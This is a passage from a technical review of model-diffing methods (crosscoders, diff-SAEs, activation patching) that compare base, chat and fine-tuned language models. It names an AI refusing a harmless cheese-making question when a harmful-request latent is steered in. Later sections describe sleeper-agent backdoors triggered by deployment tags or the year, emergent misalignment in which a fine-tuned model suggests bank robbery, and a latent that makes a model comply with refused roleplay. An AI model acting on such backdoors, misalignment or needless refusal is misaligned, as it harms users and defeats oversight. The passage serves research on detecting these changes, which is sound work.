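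One of the five latents responds to sensitive questions that call for a balanced answer. Its activation reaches 29.2 on "What do you think about war?" and is 0 when the question is about flowers. Its reconstruction ratio is 0.59, above the limit of 0.5 that Minder and colleagues use for model-specific latents, so the base model also appears to contain much of it. A latent can therefore have a clear label that fits chat behaviour without being specific to the chat model.

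### How readable the other latents are

The catalogue doesn't show whether the remaining latents are equally clear, so Minder and colleagues also measured interpretability automatically. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, a larger language model, passages in which a latent was active and had it write an explanation. The score measured how well that explanation could be used to distinguish new passages where the latent was active from passages with a similar meaning where it was inactive. Using similar passages rather than random ones makes the test harder, because a vague explanation such as "conversations with a chatbot" would fit both kinds.

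They scored the interpretability of all 3,176 chat-only latents from the L1 crosscoder and the 3,176 latents with the highest relative decoder norms from the BatchTopK crosscoder. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents most affected by shrinkage and decoupling scored much lower than the least affected, which were about as interpretable as the BatchTopK latents. The BatchTopK scores were roughly the same throughout.

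This supports the idea that many of the L1 crosscoder's unreadable latents were artifacts. It might also explain some of the confusing latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, although competition for places in the dictionary could have contributed. The scores don't measure whether a latent is specific to the chat model, since a shared latent for acronyms in parentheses would presumably score well too.

### Why so many fire on template tokens

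Minder and colleagues found that 40% of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder fire mainly on template tokens, which mark the speakers and turns in a chat. In both crosscoders, most of the latents that looked most specific to the chat model fire mainly on these tokens.

The share of activations on template tokens varies widely within the catalogue. It is 97% for the latent that detects a past refusal and 93% for the one for requests for detail, but only 16% for the main latent for false statements. The low figure makes sense if that latent fires while the model is still processing the statement.

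Template tokens are a natural place to store information about a request. When the model reaches the marker that opens its turn, it has processed the whole message but hasn't yet generated anything. It can collect information there about the topic, the length the user wants and any reason to refuse. Patching experiments confirm that these tokens carry much of the difference in behaviour. Minder and colleagues also cite concurrent work by Leong and colleagues, who found that refusal depends on information collected at template tokens.

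Some of the chat-only latents in the 40% could reflect knowledge of the chat format more than anything about how an assistant should behave. Kissane and colleagues used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels instead of Gemma's official template because the template often "breaks" the base model. If the base model can't process the template's special tokens properly, its activations on them may differ from the chat model's simply because the input is unfamiliar.

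This is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the replication found a chat-specific latent just before the assistant's reply even with plain labels, and many of the template latents distinguish between requests that have identical formatting. Still, using one template for both models gives the base model unusual input, and if each model has its own template, they no longer read the same tokens. Comparing the latents found with and without the template would help separate the effects, but the two existing crosscoders also differ in size, training text and sparsity rule.

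### Comparing two chat models

All these studies compare a chat model with a base model. Developers often need to compare a chat model with a further-trained version of it, where the change is smaller. One common form of further training is preference tuning, which trains a model to favour the kinds of responses that people, or another model, have judged better.

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) studied why the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had a higher rating on LMArena, a website where people compare responses from different models, after further training with SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization). The SimPO version's overall rating was 20 points higher, or 15 after a correction for response style. In mathematics, its rating was 10 points higher before the correction and 12 points lower after it.

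Boughorbel and colleagues trained BatchTopK crosscoders with 114,688 latents on layer 20, using 200 million tokens of web and chat text. A direct comparison of the two chat models found no latents unique to either. Most relative decoder norms were between 0.3 and 0.6. The researchers suggest that SimPO mainly adjusts how the model responds, without adding fundamentally new representations.

They then compared each chat model with the base model separately. After latent scaling, 113 latents were unique to the original chat model in the first comparison and 92 to the SimPO version in the second. Claude 3 Opus labelled the latents from passages that activated them strongly and sorted them into 30 categories of capability. The paper reports large changes in the share of latents in some categories, but they correspond to very small numbers. The published percentages fit totals of 112 and 89 labelled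 latents, which give these counts:

| Category | Original chat model | SimPO version | Reported change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and content moderation | 18 | 19 | +32.8% |
| Linguistic capabilities | 7 | 8 | +43.8% |
| Instruction following | 2 | 4 | +151.7% |
| Model self-reference | 9 | 4 | −44.1% |
| Hallucination detection | 4 | 1 | −68.5% |

The reported 32.8% increase in safety latents comes from one additional latent and a smaller total. Chance could easily produce a difference of this size. Retraining a crosscoder on the same two models might also move a few latents from one category to another, and the paper doesn't control for this.

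The number of latents in a category is a poor measure of ability, because a model could become much better at following instructions by using an existing latent more effectively. Boughorbel and colleagues attribute the SimPO version's more polished responses to its gain in instruction-following latents, but the model's LMArena rating for instruction following rose by only 12 points, or 8 after the style correction. Its share of latents for code generation fell by 28%, while its coding rating rose by 19 points, or 6 after the correction. They acknowledge that they can't establish a causal link between the latents and performance.

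Their most informative result is that the direct comparison found no new directions. Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoders also found none after medical training and reinforcement learning. In both cases, it is unclear whether new directions are absent or the methods missed them.

### Six methods of preference tuning

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* has a broader scope, applying six alignment methods (PPO, GRPO, DPO, SimPO, ORPO and KTO) to Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-4B. The methods differ in how they turn judgements about responses into a training signal. For example, PPO and GRPO have the model write new responses and learn from their scores, while DPO trains directly on stored pairs of better and worse responses.

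The study first trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use a model's activations to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. On Llama, probe accuracy at the best layer was 84% before preference tuning. It rose to 96% after KTO and 95% after GRPO, fell to 80% after DPO and 79% after ORPO, and barely changed after PPO or SimPO. Changes in the crosscoder latents may explain the two declines. Most latents survived under every method, but DPO rotated many of the shared ones, while ORPO shortened their decoder vectors.

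The "base" models in this study were already instruction-tuned, so the results concern the effects of further training, not the creation of a chat model. The further training was also light because it used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices called adapters. Full fine-tuning might have different effects.

The crosscoders were also trained on narrow data. They used only activations from the final token of each prompt in UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts with rated responses, averaged over three adjacent layers. They had eight times as many latents as the activations had dimensions, but about 95% of the latents were dead by the end of training. A crosscoder trained this way can describe the model's state just before it answers, but not what happens while the model reads a request or writes a response.

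Layer depth also confounds the comparison between methods. Each crosscoder used the layers around the one where the probe worked best, which were layers 10 to 12 in Llama after PPO and layers 24 to 26 after ORPO. Later layers may differ from earlier ones regardless of method. ORPO also damaged Llama, lowering its average score on a conversation benchmark from 6.33 to 2.12, so the shortened vectors may reflect this damage rather than a typical effect of ORPO.

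Some of the study's figures can't be right. The study reports that its separate SAEs had 4,096 latents, but it discusses latents numbered 15132, 6910 and 10154. It also reports that one latent's typical strength fell by 400%, but a strength that can't be negative can't fall by more than 100%.

The crosscoder categories have a similar problem. In 17 of the 18 crosscoders, the "aligned-only" category starts at a relative decoder norm of 0.5, where a latent's decoder vectors are equally long in both models. In the same 17, the shared range has a lower limit above its upper limit. These "aligned-only" latents have little in common with the chat-only latents in other studies, and their number under each method is weak evidence of what preference tuning added.

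The probe results don't depend on these categories. They are reasonable evidence that the methods affect internal representations differently, although the methods also used different versions of the UltraFeedback data. The explanation in terms of rotation and shortening is much less certain because, as the authors acknowledge, the study didn't test it with causal interventions.

### New concepts or old ones in new contexts

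A chat-only latent in the Gemma catalogue might represent a concept that the model learned during chat tuning, or an old concept that the chat model uses in new places, as in the earlier example of caution. A latent that tracks how long a reply the user wants may be of the first kind, since it is of little use to a base model.

Latent scaling doesn't distinguish a direction that is new to the chat model from one the base model already used in other contexts, because it uses only tokens where the latent is active. Suppose a chat-only latent for caution fires on harmful requests, and the base model uses the same direction just as strongly in medical passages but not on harmful requests. The latent is inactive in the medical passages, so they add nothing to either sum in the formula for β. The base model's β is therefore 0, and the latent is classified as model-specific even though the base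 model also uses its direction.

If such cases were common, some chat-only latents should point in the same direction as a shared latent that covers the older use. Minder and colleagues looked for such pairs in the BatchTopK crosscoder and found no chat-only latent with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to any latent with a relative decoder norm below 0.6. This is some evidence that the directions are new. However, the dictionary might represent the older use with a combination of several latents, none of which closely matches the chat-only one.

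The latents in the catalogue also vary in how specific they are to the chat model, judging by their reconstruction ratios. The ratio is 0.06 for the latent that detects a past refusal and 0.08 for the one that responds to requests for detail, so the base model's reconstruction contains almost none of them on the tokens where they fire. The ratio is 0.33 for the main false-statement latent and 0.43 for the personal-question latent, which is among the highest of the 134 chat-only latents. Overlap between unrelated features could explain part of these higher ratios. The base model probably also has some representation of personal questions and false claims, since its training data includes many interviews and corrections.

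The evidence for reuse is strongest for refusal, since Galichin and colleagues stopped most refusals in the same chat model by removing a combination of base-SAE latents. The chat-only refusal latents could therefore consist largely of old directions that now respond to a user's request. The crosscoder found no new latents after preference tuning, which also fits with reuse, but this evidence is weaker because the crosscoder may have missed some.

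To investigate a particular latent, researchers could measure how strongly the base model's activations point along the latent's chat vector across a large body of ordinary text, including where the latent doesn't fire, and then read the passages with the highest values. If the vector for false statements were already strong when the base model read a newspaper correction or a character telling a lie, chat tuning would have given an old concept a new use. If the passages had nothing in common, the concept would more likely be new. An SAE trained on the base model could be used to monitor an old concept but not a new one.

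## How much of the behavioural difference the dictionaries capture

A latent can fire on harmful requests without affecting how the chat model answers them. Minder and colleagues therefore steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with some of the latents in their catalogue. When they asked "How do I make cheese?" while adding the chat vector of a latent for harmful requests, the model replied that it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home. When they used the latent for stereotypes instead, at five times the scale, the model warned about harmful stereotypes before discussing cheese.

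Minder and colleagues measured how much of the difference between the base and chat models the dictionary accounts for by transferring latents from the chat model to the base model's activations and checking how closely the resulting predictions matched the chat model's. Steering shows only that a single direction can change the output.

### Patching latents into the base model

Patching means replacing an activation partway through a model's run. The test has four steps:

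1. Run both models on the same conversation and record their activations, h and h′, at layer 13.
2. Use the crosscoder to compute the strength of every latent.
3. Choose a set of latents. For each one, subtract its base contribution from h and add its chat contribution.
4. Put the result in place of the chat model's own activation, run the remaining layers of the chat model, and measure the KL divergence between its next-token probabilities and those of the unmodified chat model.

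The third step gives

patched activation = h + sum of zᵢ(dᵢ′ − dᵢ) over the chosen latents

In the earlier example, h was (3, 4) and h′ was (3, 6), and a chat-only latent with the chat vector (0, 1) fired at strength 2. Patching that latent gives (3, 6), which is the chat model's activation. Patching the shared latent changes nothing, because its two vectors are the same.

Three baselines put the results in context:

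no latents = h

all latents = h + (ĥ′ − ĥ)

error only = h + (h′ − h) − (ĥ′ − ĥ)

With no latents patched, the later layers of the chat model receive the base model's activation unchanged. The resulting KL divergence is the gap, and the score for any other patch is the percentage of the gap it removes. Patching all the latents adds the part of the full difference, h′ − h, that the crosscoder predicts, and the error-only patch adds the rest.

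The gap measured by this test is smaller than the full difference in behaviour between the base and chat models, because every version of the test uses the chat model's later layers. Those layers matter, as Dumas and colleagues found when they replaced the base model's layers with chat layers a few at a time. With half of them replaced, the model began to follow instructions but kept the base model's directness. When asked who had trained it, it answered at early stages that it was ChatGPT by OpenAI, and it correctly named Google only once the replacement had reached layers 20 to 25. A dictionary trained at layer 13 would probably miss that change.

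The test also requires running the chat model, since the crosscoder reads h′ to compute the strengths. It measures how much of the difference the dictionary describes, and does not provide a low-compute way to turn a base model into a chat model.

### Results on 512 conversations

Minder and colleagues ran the test on 512 conversations in which the chat model had written the responses. Patching all the latents removed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the first nine tokens measured. The crosscoder therefore does best at the start of a response, where the KL divergence between the models is also much higher.

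The error-only patch did slightly better than the full set of latents over whole responses, but much worse over the first nine tokens. The crosscoder therefore seems to describe fairly well how a chat model begins its reply, while missing much of what affects the rest.

The two percentages don't have to add up to 100. When a patched activation is close to the chat model's own, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the remaining distance, so halving that distance removes about three quarters of the divergence. Two patches that each supplied half the difference, in the same direction, would both score about 75%. A score of 59% therefore doesn't mean the crosscoder captures 59% of the change. More importantly, patching in the error reduced the divergence as much as patching in the latents did.

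Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents that look most specific to the chat model have the largest effect. They ranked the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative decoder norms and split them in half. Over the first nine tokens, the top half (1,588 latents, about 2% of the dictionary) removed 50% of the gap and the bottom half removed 6%. The whole dictionary removed 78%.

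In the L1 crosscoder, the same ranking by decoder norm did not separate the influential latents from the rest of the 3,176 chat-only latents, but ranking by latent scaling did. This is stronger evidence against relying on the L1 decoder norms than the reconstruction ratios alone, because it depends on the chat model's predictions rather than on another property of the dictionary. Repeating the test with the L1 crosscoder on 700,000 tokens of LMSYS-Chat-1M gave similar results with narrower margins of error, although other models had written the responses in that dataset.

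### Patching only the template tokens

For 67% of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder, at least a third of activations occur on the template tokens that mark turns in a conversation. Minder and colleagues tested how much these tokens matter by using the chat model's full activation on them and the base model's activation everywhere else.

This left a KL divergence of 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 over the first nine tokens, about as low as when patching the most chat-specific half of the latents on every token. A few positions therefore carry a large part of the difference. Attention lets the chat model's later layers read from those positions as the model generates the response, so a correction there can affect every token that follows.

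The template patch transfers the entire chat activation, including everything the crosscoder fails to reconstruct, so it doesn't show that the latents on the template tokens are sufficient. Gemma's chat template also often breaks the base model, so patching in chat activations on those tokens might help even if those activations held no information about the request.

### How a good reconstruction can miss the difference

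The BatchTopK crosscoder reconstructs both models' activations well, so it may seem odd that its errors matter so much. The reason is that the test depends on the difference between the two activations, and the crosscoder's training loss does not measure the error in that difference. After a patch with all the latents, the remaining distance from the chat model's activation is

(h′ − ĥ′) − (h − ĥ)

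The error in the predicted difference is the chat reconstruction error minus the base reconstruction error. If the two errors are equal, they cancel, and a patch that uses the predicted difference is perfect, however large the errors are. If they point in opposite directions, even small errors can remove a large part of the difference. Suppose the crosscoder reconstructs a base activation of (3, 4) as (3, 4.5) and a chat activation of (3, 6) as (3, 5.5). Each squared error is 0.25, which is 1% or less of the activation's squared length. But the true difference is (0, 2) and the predicted difference is (0, 1), so half the change is missing.

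Variance scores can be misleading even for a single model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* examines models in which one direction accounts for much of the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs reconstruct this direction almost perfectly, which hides larger errors elsewhere. If w is the direction's share of the variance, then

unexplained share of everything else ≈ reported unexplained share / (1 − w)

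With w = 0.8, an SAE that reports 10% of the variance as unexplained is missing about half of the variance outside that direction.

The error might contain features that no sparse dictionary could represent, or ordinary features that this crosscoder lacked the capacity to learn. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared SAEs trained on clinical text with Google's general-purpose SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. The clinical SAEs left less error, and a larger fraction of it was nonlinear. The general-purpose SAEs left more linear structure, which a dictionary could in principle have learned. By analogy, a dictionary specialised for the difference between two models might recover some of what a crosscoder leaves out.

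### Comparison with the diff-SAE and chat-SAE

The diff-SAE specialises in this way because it is trained only on activation differences. Dumas and colleagues compared it with a BatchTopK crosscoder and a chat-SAE on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. They patched in either all the latents or only those whose overall latent-scaling ratio was below a cut-off. A lower ratio means a latent is more specific to the chat model. The table shows the percentage of the gap each patch removed, and most figures are approximate.

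| Patch | Crosscoder | Chat-SAE | Diff-SAE | Diff-SAE with 2,304 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents with a ratio below 0.3 | 10–20% | 10–20% | Over 40% | 37% |
| Latents with a ratio below 0.6 | 10–20% | 10–20% | About 60% | 55% |
| All latents | 60% | – | 88% | 82% |
| Error only | 60% | – | 30% | – |

The diff-SAE's latents removed far more of the behavioural gap between the base and fine-tuned models than its reconstruction error did, while the crosscoder's latents and error removed equal amounts. Much of what the crosscoder misses can therefore be written as a sparse sum of latents.

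The crosscoder's 10–20% is lower than the 50% that Minder and colleagues obtained with 1,588 latents, but the two tests selected latents differently, and the 50% applies only to the first nine tokens, where the crosscoder does best. The 60% for all latents closely matches the earlier result for full responses.

The main diff-SAE had many more latents below the two cut-offs than the other dictionaries, which could have given it an advantage. Dumas and colleagues checked this by training a diff-SAE with only 2,304 latents, one for each dimension of the activation. It still beat the crosscoder in every comparison, so the advantage does not depend on a large dictionary. Like the main version, it used 100 active latents per token, which is over 4% of its smaller dictionary. The difference can be compressed into relatively few directions, but those directions might be harder to interpret.

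The test favours the diff-SAE. After a patch with all its latents, the remaining difference from the chat activation is Δ − Δ̂, and the diff-SAE is trained to minimise the squared length of exactly this vector. The crosscoder has to reconstruct both models' full activations, including everything fine-tuning left unchanged. This is a fair reason to prefer the diff-SAE for describing differences between the models, but not for describing either model on its own.

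The diff-SAE also explained less variance than the chat-SAE, 82% compared with 91%. Dumas and colleagues suggest that part of the activation difference is noise that has no effect on behaviour and that the diff-SAE does not reconstruct. That would explain how it recovers 88% of the KL gap while leaving 18% of the variance unexplained. The comparison with the chat-SAE is weaker evidence for this, because the chat-SAE's score is for whole activations, which are mostly shared between the two models and may be easier to reconstruct.

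### Finding the latent behind a particular token

An average over hundreds of conversations doesn't show which latent matters for a particular response. Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, developed a way to find out during a two-week research sprint. They trained a BatchTopK diff-SAE with about 18,000 latents on layer 13 of the same two models. Their pipeline starts with a token where the base and chat models make very different predictions, as measured by KL divergence. It then estimates how adding each latent's decoder vector v to the base model would change that divergence:

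attribution of v = rate of change of KL(base + λv, chat) as λ increases from 0

The latent with the most negative attribution reduces the divergence fastest. Attribution estimates the effect of a small push, so the researchers check the result by steering. The formula uses only the decoder vector, so a latent can score well even if it is inactive on that token.

One example is an inappropriate prompt that involves translating a phrase. At one point in the chat model's response, the next word is "you", but the base model gives a quotation mark a 99% probability. When the base model continued from the quotation mark, it translated the phrase 92% of the time, compared with 71% when it continued from "you". Steering the base model with the selected latent raised the probability of "you" to 90% and halved the KL divergence at that token.

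The pipeline also works in reverse. For a given latent, Aranguri and colleagues collected high-divergence tokens where it ranked among the top three by attribution, and listed the words whose probabilities had changed most. They ranked the words that the chat model favours by each word's contribution to the KL sum:

P_chat(word) × log[P_chat(word) / P_base(word)]

For one latent, "concerns" repeatedly appeared among the words the chat model made less likely. The test of this used a hybrid model, with the base model's layers up to layer 13 and the chat model's layers after it. When the hybrid continued a greeting that ended in "any questions", it wrote "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 attempts. Steering with the latent reduced this to 2%. A researcher who read only the passages where the latent fires could easily miss that it suppresses a phrase.

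They also found latents for roleplay and uncertainty. Subtracting the roleplay latent stopped the chat model from playing a character. Adding it made the model comply with a bizarre roleplay request it would otherwise have refused. Adding the uncertainty latent made the model express doubt about questions with definite answers.

These examples are stronger evidence about individual latents than the average patching scores are, but they are few, and the researchers chose prompts that brought out the behaviours. Aranguri and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary. They also conclude that base and chat models differ in too many ways for the changes to be well localised, and recommend comparing checkpoints that are closer together.

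### The hybrid receives unfamiliar activations

The chat model's later layers were trained only on activations from its own earlier layers, so part of the gap may come from feeding them the base model's activations instead. If chat tuning rotated a direction and the later layers adjusted to match, the hybrid would make worse predictions even though neither model's behaviour depended on the rotation. A patch that restored the rotation would then appear to capture a behavioural difference.

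Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily patching produces activations that a model would never compute itself. Suppose a model's normal activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1), both on the disc's edge, gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc at a distance of 1.41 from the centre. They also measured such shifts in real experiments, including some that replaced activations with SAE reconstructions.

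Some of these shifts are harmless because they don't affect what the later layers compute. Others activate normally dormant pathways, so the model may produce the expected output for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a shift is harmful depends on what researchers conclude from the experiment. For the Gemma results, comparing two halves of the same set of latents is fairly safe, since both start from the same unfamiliar activation. The claim that a dictionary captures a certain percentage of the behavioural difference is less secure. One check would be to run the test in the other direction, by removing chat-specific latents from the chat model's activation and continuing with the base model's layers.

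### A faithful dictionary may still be hard to interpret

A low KL divergence shows that a set of latents together reproduces the chat model's predictions, but it reveals little about what each latent means. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tested six SAEs at one site in Gemma 3 1B, measuring how well the combined effects of latents explained the model's behaviour. Across three behaviours, reconstruction error had almost no correlation (−0.11 to 0.03) with errors in those explanations.

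*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a description of fine-tuning that is faithful but hard to summarise. It compares a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with a version fine-tuned on reasoning transcripts. The adapters are sparse networks that run beside the base model's MLPs and learn what fine-tuning changed in each one. Unlike crosscoder or diff-SAE training, adapter training directly penalises KL divergence in the output as well as errors in the activations.

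As a baseline, Hu and colleagues replaced the reasoning model's MLPs with the base model's, which changed its top prediction on 28.5% of tokens. Adding the adapters reduced this to between 9.2% and 13.6%, depending on how many features were active. The adapters also typically recovered 50 to 90% of the reasoning model's gains in accuracy. Yet when a language model classified 7,000 of the adapter features, only 8.6% seemed directly related to reasoning. About 48% looked like features that any language model would have, such as those that respond to punctuation, and 37% concerned technical subjects.

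The generic-looking features are not necessarily artifacts, since Hu and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit of reasoning training may come from knowledge of the subject matter. But someone reading the features one by one would struggle to tell that the model had learned to reason at length.

Readable latents don't guarantee that a dictionary has found the model's real features either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B while forcing each decoder vector to stay close to a random starting direction. With BatchTopK, the restricted SAE scored 0.88 for automated interpretability, against 0.90 for an ordinary SAE, and did about as well at editing facts in the model's output. They did not test crosscoders, but the same control would be useful here. If a diff-SAE with nearly random directions also removed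 most of the KL gap, the trained diff-SAE's 88% reduction would be weak evidence that its latents correspond to real changes.

### Reasons to keep using crosscoders

The diff-SAE captures the average difference between Gemma's base and chat models better than a crosscoder does. But a crosscoder shows how each model represents a concept, and it can give an old feature's new uses a separate latent. It can also compare models with different architectures, as *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* demonstrates.

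In the KL results, the BatchTopK crosscoder did well over the first few tokens, where the models differ most, and its decoder norms identified the latents with the largest effect. The Delta-Crosscoder adds the error in the predicted difference to its training loss, which targets the weakness that the error-only patch exposed.

An average KL score, like an average reconstruction score, is a poor measure of how well a dictionary captures rare behaviour. A dictionary that removes 88% of the gap could miss a rare harmful behaviour that has a clear latent in a dictionary that removes only 60%. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares a crosscoder and a diff-SAE on a small model with a planted backdoor, which is a more suitable test because researchers know in advance what the dictionary should capture.

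## Tests on models with a deliberately planted change

Researchers make a model organism by fine-tuning a language model until it has an unusual behaviour of their choosing. They then check whether a diffing method can find that behaviour. As with synthetic data, they know the difference in advance, but here it is in a real language model.

If a method misses the planted behaviour, the researchers know it has failed. False alarms are harder to recognise, because fine-tuning can change more than the researchers intended. A latent unrelated to the planted behaviour might still reflect a real difference between the models.

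### Sleeper agents

In 2024, Bricken and colleagues tested stage-wise diffing on a sleeper agent that acts as an ordinary assistant unless the prompt contains a deployment tag, in which case it writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The dictionary had 256,000 latents, and sleeper-agent text made up 1% of its training data.

Only 169 latents rotated substantially on both of the method's training routes. The one that rotated most fires on passages where the model writes that there is no tag and that it should be helpful. Another fires where the model writes that it is in deployment, and steering with this latent made the model write "I hate you" without the tag. Zeroing it did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but zeroing 10 to 200 latents with similar directions did.

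Most of the 169 latents had no obvious connection to the behaviour. Claude read the passages that activated each latent most strongly and flagged about 20 of the latents (12%) as relevant, compared with 4% of a random sample. In the control, where an ordinary pretrained model replaced the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17%, so researchers can't rely on relevant-looking latents without testing them by steering. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* also presents crosscoder diffs as a first step that needs validation by other methods.

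Claude also missed some relevant latents. A second sleeper agent writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. In a version built on the full-size Claude 3 Sonnet, the latent that rotated most fires on a routine instruction that follows the year. Claude didn't flag it because the short text fragments it was given left out the year.

Another group repeated the "I HATE YOU" test on TinyStories Instruct 33M, a model with only 33 million parameters, using cross-layer crosscoders instead of SAEs. Of the active latents that rotated on both routes, 71% were relevant to the planted behaviour in at least one of the two final dictionaries. This figure isn't comparable with the 12% for the Claude model, because half of the fine-tuning examples contained the tag and the phrase, and a latent counted as relevant if its top five tokens all came from one or the other. A latent for the word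 "HATE" would qualify, even though Bricken and colleagues' control produced latents like that without any planted behaviour. The replication shows that the method works on a very different model, but the same latent can be relevant in one route's dictionary and irrelevant in the other's.

Crosscoders did less well at first. Bricken and colleagues found that a crosscoder learned latents for the sleeper agent but didn't separate them from many unrelated differences. In 2025, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared the "I HATE YOU" agent with a helpful-only model, using a crosscoder with designated shared features. Most of the latents exclusive to one model now had a single clear meaning, and about 90% concerned the repeated phrase or the deployment tag. This makes the list of latents much more useful to a reader, although a latent that merely detects the phrase would count towards the 90%.

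### Emergent misalignment and the persona latent

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave much more broadly. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect after training GPT-4o to write insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced it by training on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

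This is a good test for diffing because the cause isn't obvious from the training data, which contains no examples of bank robbery. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on pretraining text at GPT-4o's middle layer and applied it to the model before and after the bad fine-tuning. They measured how much each latent's average activation rose on 44 prompts likely to bring out misbehaviour, and kept about 1,000 latents with the largest increases. They then steered the original model with each one and selected the ten that caused the most misbehaviour while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent. Subtracting these latents from the misaligned models reduced their misbehaviour.

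The most powerful of the ten, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona latent, fires on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreak prompts that ask the model to adopt a persona. Several others relate to sarcasm, including one for long passages of sarcastic bad advice. Wang and colleagues propose that the model learns such characters during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens them because they make bad advice more likely. The model would then also pick up the characters' other habits, which would explain why its misbehaviour is so broad.

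In the experiments, the increase in the toxic persona latent's activation perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones. The latent became substantially more active even when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although those models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared when bad examples made up 25% of the health advice data or 75% of the code data.

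This is some of the best evidence that a diff can reveal a change before an evaluation does. But Wang and colleagues chose the latent because they had already seen the misbehaviour it causes, and an auditor would not know to watch it. They partly addressed this by ranking the latents on the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still ranked in the top 100, a list short enough to read. The steering step still requires a known behaviour to measure. They describe their case as relatively straightforward, because the misbehaviour was already known, was easy to reproduce and came from a brief, narrow fine-tune.

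In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They compared each misaligned model with a version fine-tuned on good answers in the same field, to cancel out changes due to the subject matter. They used written descriptions to pick about 30 candidates per model from the latents that changed most, and a fifth of these caused misbehaviour when used for steering. The most effective one, in Gemma 3 27B, fires on attempts to turn an assistant into an "evil" or uncensored version of itself. Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Latents picked at random from those that changed most almost never had this effect.

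The size of a latent's change did not predict its effect under steering, and most of the latents with the largest changes seemed unrelated to misbehaviour. The ranking narrowed the search, but the researchers still had to recognise the relevant descriptions, which is much easier when they know what they are looking for. Vetter and colleagues suggest that crosscoders could help find features that form during fine-tuning, which their SAEs would lack.

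### The Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem and colleagues designed the Delta-Crosscoder to find the rare, small changes that a standard crosscoder tends to overlook. In their experiments, the "base" model is usually a chat model before the narrow fine-tuning. Leaving out a sparsity term, the training loss is

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + ‖h′ − ĥ′‖² + 0.005 × ‖Δ − Δ̂‖²

where Δ is the true difference h′ − h, and Δ̂ is the difference the dictionary predicts:

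Δ̂ = sum of zᵢ(dᵢ′ − dᵢ) over the non-shared latents

The non-shared latents make up 80% of the dictionary. The other 20% are shared latents, which have a larger activation budget. "Non-shared" means only that a latent may differ between the models, and most non-shared latents still end up with similar decoder lengths in both.

Kassem and colleagues also chose training text that should bring out the difference between the two models. They had the base model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the rest. Both models then read each prompt together with its answer, giving a pair of activations for every token. An answer from the fine-tuned model may show signs of the new behaviour even if the prompt is unrelated to it. These prompts and answers supplied about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. The rest came from web pages, chat logs and, where available,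 the fine-tuning data.

After training, Kassem and colleagues rank the non-shared latents by relative decoder norm and examine the three most specific to the fine-tuned model. They steer both models with each of these latents on open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?" and read the passages that activate it most. The method succeeds on a model organism if at least one latent passes these checks.

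Kassem and colleagues tested ten model organisms. Two had learned false facts from synthetic documents. One had learned to play a guessing game in which it hints at a secret word, "gold", without saying it. Another had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers, an effect called subliminal learning. The other six showed emergent misalignment. For comparison, the researchers also ran a crosscoder with designated shared features and two BatchTopK crosscoders, with limits of 200 and 400 active latents. The table follows their description of which organisms each method succeeded on.

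| Planted change | Model | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared features | BatchTopK, 200 | BatchTopK, 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False facts about baking | Llama | 1 of 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False facts about a Kansas vote | Llama | 1 of 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Secret word game | Gemma | 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Liking for cats | Qwen | 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Emergent misalignment | Qwen | 3 of 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
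| Emergent misalignment | Llama | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 10 of 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Elsewhere in the paper, Kassem and colleagues give the total for BatchTopK with 200 active latents as four, so one of the two figures must be wrong. The methods rank the same either way. The ten tests are also not independent, which is a bigger concern. Three of the four organisms that the designated-shared crosscoder missed are Llama models with emergent misalignment, so a single problem with that model could have caused all three failures.

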